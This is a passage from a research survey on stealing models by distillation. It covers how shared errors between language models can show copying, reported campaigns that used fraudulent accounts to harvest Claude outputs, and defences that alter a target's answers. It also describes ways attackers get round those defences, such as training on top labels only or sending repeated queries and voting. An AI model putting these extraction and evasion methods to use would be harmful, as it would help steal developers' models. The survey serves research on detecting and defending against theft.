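$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}.$$

CAPA is $(c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}})/(1-c_{\text{exp}})$, so zero again means no more agreement than chance. Unlike error consistency, it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

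Because CAPA uses probabilities, it can give even an exact copy of a stolen model a low score. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.7 and each of three wrong options 0.1 on every question. An exact copy has $c_{\text{obs}}=0.49+0.03=0.52$, which equals $c_{\text{exp}}$, so CAPA is zero. Real models' confidence varies between questions, but a copy of an unsure model can still score low. Giving the top answer a probability of 1, which Goel and colleagues allow when probabilities are unavailable, avoids the problem.

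They applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, and compared each model with others of similar accuracy. The mistakes of more capable models were more alike. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. To keep distillation from distorting the result, they compared only models from different developers. This rules out distillation within a company, but not one company training on another's outputs.

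*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the corresponding figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

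Having the same developer raised agreement between models on HuggingFace by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more than an average pair. Two strong models from rival companies may therefore share more mistakes than a strong and a weak model from the same company.

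Later measurements gave similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. Among leading models, errors correlated at 0.42 across companies and 0.40 within Google's Gemini family, but at only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker open one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate unknown quantities, and their errors correlated at 0.591 whether or not the models came from the same family.

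### Why shared mistakes are weak evidence of copying

Some wrong answers are common among both people and models. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) compared models' wrong choices with those of human students on questions with three wrong options. The smallest model picked the wrong answer students chose most often 51.6% of the time, and the largest did so 59.3% of the time. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models trained on much of the same text may also learn the same errors from it.

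Wrong answer keys can also make models appear to share errors. Suppose that 2% of a test's keys are wrong and that two models, each with a measured accuracy of 95%, answer those questions correctly. Two fifths of each model's recorded mistakes are then right answers, and the models agree on all of them. This effect grows as models improve, because faulty keys account for a larger share of the remaining mistakes. Faulty keys were not the main cause of shared errors in the study of small models, where an audit flagged 5.5% of the items and removing them changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%.

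Copying can wrongly look certain if we ignore how often independent models make the same errors. Suppose two models both fail 100 questions and give the same wrong answer on 70 of them, and that a real copy would do so 80% of the time. If independent models agreed 33% of the time, this result would multiply the odds of copying by more than ten billion. If they agree 60% of the time, as on Helm, it roughly halves the odds. The calculation treats the questions as independent, which exaggerates the first figure, but the baseline still determines whether the result is evidence for or against copying.

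Very high agreement is still hard to dismiss. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of 14,042 questions. The two models gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of these, differing on only about four questions. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the models. A shared base model or a mistake in the leaderboard's records could produce this much agreement as easily as copying could.

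A better test compares the suspect with models whose history is known. In *Poster*, a preliminary study, Chen and Du (2026) trained two groups of small models, one on a teacher's written reasoning and one on reference answers alone. They scored each model on how well it predicted the teacher's reasoning, and used the second group to estimate how unusual a suspect's score would be for a model trained without distillation. The test detected every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02. However, the study used only one teacher, and an investigator who doesn't know how a real suspect was built may choose the wrong comparison models.

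### What distilled models inherit

Most studies of distillation report how accurate the student becomes. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, also measured how often students gave the teacher's final answer. Small Qwen models agreed with a larger one on up to 94.5% of the problems in one arithmetic test. Students that agreed more with the teacher were generally not more accurate, and on that test they were less accurate. Distillation also made the students' written reasoning more like the teacher's, as measured by BLEU, but this similarity had little relation to their performance. Ramesh and colleagues don't report agreement separately for the teacher's mistakes and its correct answers, so it is unknown how often the students repeated the mistakes.

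*ErrOPD* (2026) isolates a mistake by planting one. Its researchers trained teachers to cut lists short after the seventh item, and then had students learn from the teacher's probabilities while writing their own answers. They compared two losses. For teacher probabilities $T$ and student probabilities $S$,

$$\text{forward}=\sum_y T(y)\log\frac{T(y)}{S(y)},\qquad \text{reverse}=\sum_y S(y)\log\frac{S(y)}{T(y)}.$$

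One teacher made the mistake in 2.25% of its answers. A student that never makes the mistake has a reverse loss of only $-\log 0.9775$, or 0.023, but the forward loss grows without limit as a student's probability of making it approaches zero. Consistent with this, students trained with the forward loss made the mistake in 1.5% of their answers, about two thirds of the teacher's rate, while students trained with the reverse loss never made it in 6,400 answers. When the teacher's rate was 48%, students trained with the forward loss made the mistake about half as often as the teacher.

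Many thieves see only the target's text and train the copy to give that text a high probability. On average, this minimises the forward loss, so their copies may also inherit rare mistakes. However, *ErrOPD*'s students learned from their own answers and had more information than these thieves have.

The best-controlled comparison comes from physics, where classifiers identify the particles that produced sprays of debris in a collider. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared 30 distilled students with the same students trained without a teacher. Every distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than its counterpart did, and the extra mistakes were specific to that teacher. Distillation also removed many more mistakes than it added, so a student can inherit errors and still be better at the task.

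### Distillation on an industrial scale

Developers now accuse rivals of distilling their models without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also called distillation a widely used and legitimate training method. That month, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a letter to a US House committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million conversations. China has publicly rejected such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies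 warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated, based on early evidence, that harvested data had fallen by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. All these numbers come from the companies that say they were attacked.

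The alleged campaigns sought skills such as coding and using software tools, so their motive was theft in the earlier sense, and a thief does not want to copy mistakes. Anthropic's case against the three laboratories also rested on evidence other than shared errors. DQChannels' *Anthropic flags industrial scale distillation attacks* lists internet addresses, metadata, signs in the infrastructure and confirmation from industry partners. Such evidence depends on the distiller using the service directly, but Tom's Hardware reports that some developers also buy logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts. To prove copying in those cases, an accuser would have to rely more on the models' outputs and show that they are more alike than the outputs of rival models are anyway.

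## What happens when the target's answers are altered

If agreement causes transfer, preventing copies from agreeing with the target should also make them less useful for preparing attacks. Experiments can test this by measuring both agreement and transfer, with and without a defence that alters the target's answers. Most experiments measure only the copy's accuracy, because their designers wanted to protect the owner's investment. Owners can also monitor incoming queries, which Oliynyk and colleagues count among the most common defences, but detecting an attack doesn't change what a copy learns from the answers.

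### Withheld and rounded probabilities

An owner can round the target's probabilities, return only the highest ones, or return only the top label. In 2022, OpenAI's interface returned only the top 2% of its models' probabilities, and AI21 Studio's only the top 0.03%, according to *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022). Honest users still get the model's top label, but they lose information about how sure the model is. For example, someone who sends doubtful cases to a human expert can't identify them from labels alone.

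*Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) tested the extreme version, in which the target returns only its top label. The thief sent 50,000 images from another source. The copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier lost only 0.2 points of accuracy, but the copy of a classifier for 200 bird species lost up to 23.4 points. *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2021) reported a much larger loss on CIFAR-10, from 85.39% to 73.64%. Pretraining may explain the difference, because the CIFAR-10 copy in *Prediction Poisoning* started from pretrained weights, and a network that already recognises objects needs less information from each answer.

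Neither experiment measured transfer, but the comparison by Juuti and colleagues did. In that comparison, hiding the probabilities made attacks transfer somewhat less often, although the copy's labels on natural images hardly changed. Rounding the probabilities should have a smaller effect on a thief who sends photographs. It would hinder one who estimates gradients more, because a tiny shift in an image often leaves the rounded probabilities unchanged.

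### Answers that misdirect the copy's training

Orekondy and colleagues go further and return probabilities that are deliberately wrong. Let $p$ be the target's true probabilities for an input, $\tilde p$ the ones it returns, and $\theta$ the surrogate's weights. When the surrogate trains on the answer $p$, its weights move in the direction

$$u(p)=-\nabla_\theta \mathcal L\big(g(x),p\big)=\sum_k p_k\,\nabla_\theta\log g_k(x).$$

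The owner looks for the answer that turns this direction as far as possible from the true one, within a limit $\varepsilon$ on the total change:

$$\max_{\tilde p}\;\Big(1-\cos\angle\big(u(\tilde p),u(p)\big)\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k|\tilde p_k-p_k|\le\varepsilon.$$

These are gradients with respect to the surrogate's weights, not the input gradients an attacker follows to craft adversarial examples. The owner can't see $\theta$, so he uses a stand-in network with random weights. He considers every answer that gives one class a probability of 1, finds the one that changes the gradient's direction most, and mixes as much of it into the true answer as the limit allows.

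Altering the target's answers lowered its accuracy on MNIST by less than one point, while the accuracy of a copy trained on 50,000 unrelated images fell from 99.1% to 69.8%. On bird images, the target's accuracy fell by two points and the copy's fell from 65.1% to 41.9%.

The top label can't change unless the limit $\varepsilon$ is at least the gap between the two highest probabilities. If a classifier gives horse a probability of 0.97 and frog 0.01, that gap is 0.96. On CIFAR-10, Orekondy and colleagues consider limits of 0.95 to 0.99 reasonable because they keep the target's accuracy within ten percentage points of the original. At those settings, the altered answers turned the copy's training direction by an average of 24.9°, even when the owner knew the copy's weights. A step at that angle still makes 91% of the intended progress, so the main effect is that the copy learns more slowly.

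A thief can also ignore the probabilities and train the copy only on the top label. In the best case, this restored all of the copy's original accuracy when the defence never changed the top label, but the copy remained 9 points less accurate against the full version of the defence. Sending the same image several times didn't help, because the defence gives the same altered answer each time.

The accuracies show that fidelity fell on MNIST. Without the defence, the target and its copy were both so accurate that they must have agreed on at least 98.5% of test images. With it, they agreed on at most about 71%. But this doesn't show that transfer fell too. The surrogate that Papernot and colleagues built from trackpad digits may have agreed with its target no more often than the defended pair did, and most of its adversarial examples still transferred.

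Gradient redirection, the method of Mazeika and colleagues, steers the copy's weights in a direction $z$ that the owner chooses. Each class has a value $v_k=z\cdot\nabla_\theta\log g_k(x)$, which measures how far raising that class's probability would push the weights along $z$. The owner then solves

$$\max_{\tilde p}\sum_k \tilde p_k v_k$$

with the same limit on the total change. The best answer moves probability from the classes with the lowest values to the class with the highest. Suppose the true answer is horse 0.7, frog 0.2 and dog 0.1, the values are 1, $-2$ and 3, and the limit is 0.4. The owner moves 0.2 from frog to dog and returns 0.7, 0 and 0.3. Finding the values costs about as much as running the stand-in network three more times, however many classes there are, whereas Prediction Poisoning needs a separate gradient for each class.

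In the full defence, every entry of $z$ is 1. Using the same direction for every query makes the pushes add up instead of cancelling out, though the choice of direction is arbitrary. The owner also trains his stand-in on the thief's queries, and the experiments assume that he has all of them before he answers any. With photographs similar to CIFAR-10 as queries, the defence raised the copy's error rate from 9.0% to 16.4% while lowering the target's accuracy by one percentage point. Prediction Poisoning raised the copy's error rate to 12.6% with the same loss of accuracy. Small changes to the probabilities had little effect, and the copy's error rate was 9.5% when the total change averaged 0.1 per answer.

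The accuracies here don't establish that fidelity fell. The undefended models had accuracies of 94% and 91%, so they could have agreed on anywhere from 85% to 97% of the test images. The defended models could have agreed on at most about 91%, which is within that range. Mazeika and colleagues report the copy's classification error, so the defense's effect on transfer is again unknown.

Altered answers have been shown to plant a chosen mistake in the copy. If the owner knows the copy's weights, he can pick $z$ so that the copy learns a particular wrong label for an image the thief never sent. In principle, he could also pick $z$ to turn the copy's input gradients away from the target's. That would test the link between gradient alignment and transfer much more directly than lowering the copy's accuracy does.

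### Ensembles that answer inconsistently

The defence by Kariyappa and colleagues leaves each model's answers unaltered but changes which model gives them. They train five models together to classify the task's own images correctly and to disagree on unrelated images. If $\tilde y_a$ and $\tilde y_b$ are two models' probabilities for an unrelated image, the penalty for agreement is

$$\log\sum_{a<b}\exp\big(\cos\angle(\tilde y_a,\tilde y_b)\big).$$

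A small secret network assigns each query to one of the five models. It usually assigns slightly altered versions of an image to the same model, so a thief can't easily collect all five models' answers to that image. The answers the thief does get jump between unrelated images, and a copy trained on them learns little about the real task.

The table gives the accuracy of copies trained on probabilities. The thief sends either images from another dataset or inputs made by the gradient-step method of Papernot and colleagues.

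| Task | Other images: single target | Other images: ensemble | Gradient steps: single target | Gradient steps: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.18% | 51.34% | 88.48% | 79.04% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 34.76% | 15.28% | 73.28% | 72.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.39% | 68.50% | 22.03% | 22.01% |
| Flowers | 69.85% | 30.15% | 11.76% | 11.40% |

Accuracy for honest users falls by less than half a percentage point, and each query runs only one of the five classifiers, plus the small network that selects it. Most of the protection on MNIST and CIFAR-10 comes from training the models to disagree, since copies of an ordinary five-model ensemble reached 88.04% and 84.25% accuracy, respectively.

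A thief can send the target five altered versions of each image and average its answers. This raised the copy's accuracy from 51.34% to 72.00% on MNIST and from 30.15% to 54.78% on flowers, but lowered it slightly on CIFAR-10.

Kariyappa and colleagues don't report transfer, but the table gives some reason to doubt that the defence would reduce it much. The defence is weakest against gradient-step queries, which Papernot and colleagues designed for preparing adversarial examples. Kariyappa and colleagues suggest that these queries stay too close to natural images to produce large jumps. Adversarial examples also stay close to natural images, so the ensemble may answer them as consistently as ordinary images. But an example made on the copy has to fool whichever of the five models receives it, and nobody has measured how much their weaknesses differ.

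### Random answers

In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, Moshruba and Parsa (2026) measured both agreement and transfer for targets that were spiking neural networks, which can run on low-power hardware. Each unit in such a network adds up its inputs, loses a little of the total at each time step, and sends an all-or-nothing pulse when the total reaches a threshold.

These networks give random answers because they receive each image as random pulses. At each of ten steps, every pixel sends a pulse with a probability equal to its brightness. A pixel of brightness 0.3 sends three pulses on average, but the number varies between runs, so the network may label the same image 4 on one query and 9 on another.

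#### The ceiling on agreement

No copy can fully agree with such a target. Suppose the target labels an image 9 on 60% of queries and 4 on the rest. The best a copy can do is always answer 9, which matches a single query 60% of the time. A perfect replica with its own random pulses would do worse, matching only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of the time. Moshruba and Parsa call the average of this ceiling the target's output consistency. If $p_c(x)$ is the probability that a query on $x$ returns class $c$, then

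$$C=\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_c p_c(x)\Big].$$

Output consistency, the ceiling on a copy's agreement with the target, was estimated by sending each input to the target 25 times. On test images, it was 99.7% for MNIST, 95.9% for Fashion-MNIST and 80.9% for CIFAR-10. On inputs with random pixel values, it was 63.6%, 83.9% and 54.7%, respectively. Dividing a copy's agreement by the ceiling gives the share of possible agreement it achieved. This share can be compared with a copy's agreement with an ordinary target, whose ceiling is 100%.

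#### The experiment

For each dataset, Moshruba and Parsa trained an ordinary and a spiking target with the same arrangement of layers. The thief saw only top labels, started with ten natural images per class and had 102,400 queries. The thief used either a query method from Papernot and colleagues or one of three from Juuti and colleagues. The adversarial examples changed each pixel by up to 64/255 of the MNIST range.

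In the table, the number before each slash is for the ordinary target and the number after it is for the spiking one. All are percentages averaged over three runs. Agreement on random inputs has not been divided by the ceiling.

| Data and query method | Test agreement | Agreement on random inputs | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one gradient step | 96.1 / 90.3 | 60.0 / 37.8 | 52.7 / 24.5 | 11.4 / 1.9 |
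| MNIST, small steps away from the class | 87.0 / 90.9 | 21.1 / 35.2 | 12.0 / 34.2 | 1.0 / 3.7 |
| MNIST, small steps towards a random class | 98.4 / 91.3 | 62.1 / 38.3 | 71.2 / 69.4 | 50.3 / 15.4 |
| MNIST, brightness shifts | 83.4 / 88.1 | 30.9 / 14.7 | 25.2 / 34.6 | 6.6 / 4.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, one gradient step | 77.5 / 77.8 | 66.3 / 58.6 | 84.0 / 54.4 | 27.9 / 5.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small steps away | 78.7 / 77.1 | 35.1 / 12.5 | 73.3 / 54.0 | 24.3 / 9.1 |
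| Fashion-MNIST, small steps towards | 80.7 / 79.2 | 66.6 / 67.7 | 85.5 / 77.9 | 53.7 / 21.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, brightness shifts | 72.8 / 73.5 | 63.2 / 17.1 | 63.5 / 51.4 | 12.1 / 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10, one gradient step | 24.4 / 26.9 | 65.4 / 18.0 | 43.7 / 30.6 | 2.3 / 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10, small steps away | 22.6 / 28.9 | 62.9 / 19.4 | 46.7 / 30.1 | 2.8 / 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10, small steps towards | 24.9 / 38.2 | 60.3 / 22.5 | 50.5 / 40.5 | 4.7 / 4.7 |
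| CIFAR-10, colour shifts | 30.7 / 35.4 | 14.6 / 37.3 | 51.0 / 40.8 | 6.4 / 7.0 |

Averaged over all twelve rows, attacks transferred less often to the spiking targets, even though the copies matched these targets slightly better on natural images, with test agreement of 66.5% compared with 64.8%. Targeted transfer fell from 17.0% to 7.7%, and untargeted transfer fell from 54.9% to 45.2%. Agreement on random inputs also fell, from 50.7% to 31.6%.

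About 60% of the fall in targeted transfer came from the small steps towards a random class on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the attack on the ordinary target worked best. On CIFAR-10, targeted attacks failed against both kinds of target, so transfer could not fall much.

Dividing by the ceiling shrinks the deficit in agreement on random inputs from 38% to 8%. Moshruba and Parsa conclude that the spiking targets' functions are not much harder to learn and that their answers are just noisier. The 8% is uncertain because it averages large differences in both directions. Leaving out the row for colour shifts on CIFAR-10, which favours the spiking target's copy, would raise the deficit to 17%. Results for the same attack also varied by up to 18 points between runs. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, many of the random inputs contain negative pixel values, which the spiking network, unlike the copy,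 treats as black.

#### Repeating each query

A thief can remove much of the noise by sending each input five times and keeping the most common answer. If the target gives a label 80% of the time, that label will be the most common of the five answers at least 94% of the time. Moshruba and Parsa tried this on MNIST with the gradient-step method. They kept the total number of queries the same, so the thief could label only a fifth as many inputs.

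| Target and queries | Test agreement | Random inputs, share of ceiling | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one query per input | 96.1% | 60.0% | 52.7% | 11.4% |
| Spiking, one query per input | 90.3% | 59.5% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| Spiking, vote over five queries | 90.2% | 65.8% | 63.6% | 12.0% |

Voting raised targeted transfer to the level seen with the ordinary target and left test agreement unchanged. It changed only the labels used to train the copy, since the finished adversarial examples were still tested on the same random target. The noise must therefore have protected the target mainly by disrupting the copy's training rather than the attacks at test time.

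The noise hardly affected the target's answers on natural digits, which still get their usual label 99.7% of the time, so it must have done most of its damage on the synthetic queries, which move away from the digits in the directions that attacks use. This is the most direct support in these experiments for the idea that a copy has to learn the target's answers on inputs like those the attacker will send. Voting raised agreement on random pixels only a little, so that agreement is again a poor indicator of transfer.

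The result covers one dataset and one query method, for which targeted transfer was low even against the ordinary target. Moshruba and Parsa didn't try voting with the method that had the largest gap, 50.3% against 15.4%. Any change of label counts as a success in the untargeted figures, so some of the 63.6% comes from the target changing its answer at random. Voting doesn't explain the six-point gap in test agreement, and Moshruba and Parsa don't explain it either. Their copies always had the ordinary target's architecture, so a mismatch with the spiking target may be part of the reason.

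Without voting, test agreement with the spiking target peaked at 89.6% after 12,800 queries and then fell to 85.9% with more queries, probably because noisy labels on unnatural inputs accumulated. A copy of the ordinary target reached 89.8% with 800 queries.

The randomness makes the target less reliable for honest users on harder tasks. The spiking target was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one on MNIST, but 2.3 points less accurate on Fashion-MNIST and 7.7 points less accurate on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, a user would get an answer other than the target's most common one about one time in five.

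### Training models not to share weaknesses

The opposite experiment is to leave the answers to natural images alone and try to remove the shared weaknesses. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) trained groups of models whose loss gradients point in different directions, so that one change to an input is less likely to fool several of them. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue that this method works poorly in practice, which fits the finding in *TRS* that misaligned gradients don't limit transfer unless the models are also smooth.

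*DVERGE* compares weaknesses directly. Take a photograph $x$ with label $y$, say a frog, and another photograph $x_s$ with label $y_s$, say a horse. For model $i$, find the image closest to the frog in the model's hidden layer $h_i$ that still looks like the horse:

$$x'_i=\arg\min_{z}\|h_i(z)-h_i(x)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

A person sees a horse in $x'_i$, but model $i$ tends to see a frog. If another model $j$ also labels it a frog, the two share the weakness. Yang and colleagues therefore measure how different two models' weaknesses are by the average loss that each gives the label "frog" on the other's images:

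$$d(i,j)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[L_i(x'_j,y)+L_j(x'_i,y)\big].$$

This loss has no upper limit, so training a model to maximise it could go wrong. They train each model instead to give the correct label, "horse", on the images that fool the others:

$$\min_i\;\mathbb E\sum_{j\ne i}L_i(x'_j,y_s).$$

The researchers train the models in turn and remake the images as the models change. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, which uses attacks on the model itself, this method lets a model keep fragile features that the other models don't rely on, which helps it stay accurate.

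Yang and colleagues tested this with small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and report that transfer between the models in a group nearly disappeared, with only a small loss of accuracy on natural images. Accurate models agree on most natural images, so this is strong evidence that such agreement isn't enough to make attacks transfer.

It is weaker evidence that such training would stop a thief. Each model learns to differ from the other members of its group, whereas a stolen copy learns from the target's answers. If the thief's queries include inputs like $x'_i$, the answers will reveal how the target handles them, and the copy can learn the target's particular weaknesses. A copy trained later can therefore still imitate a target that was trained to differ from existing classifiers.
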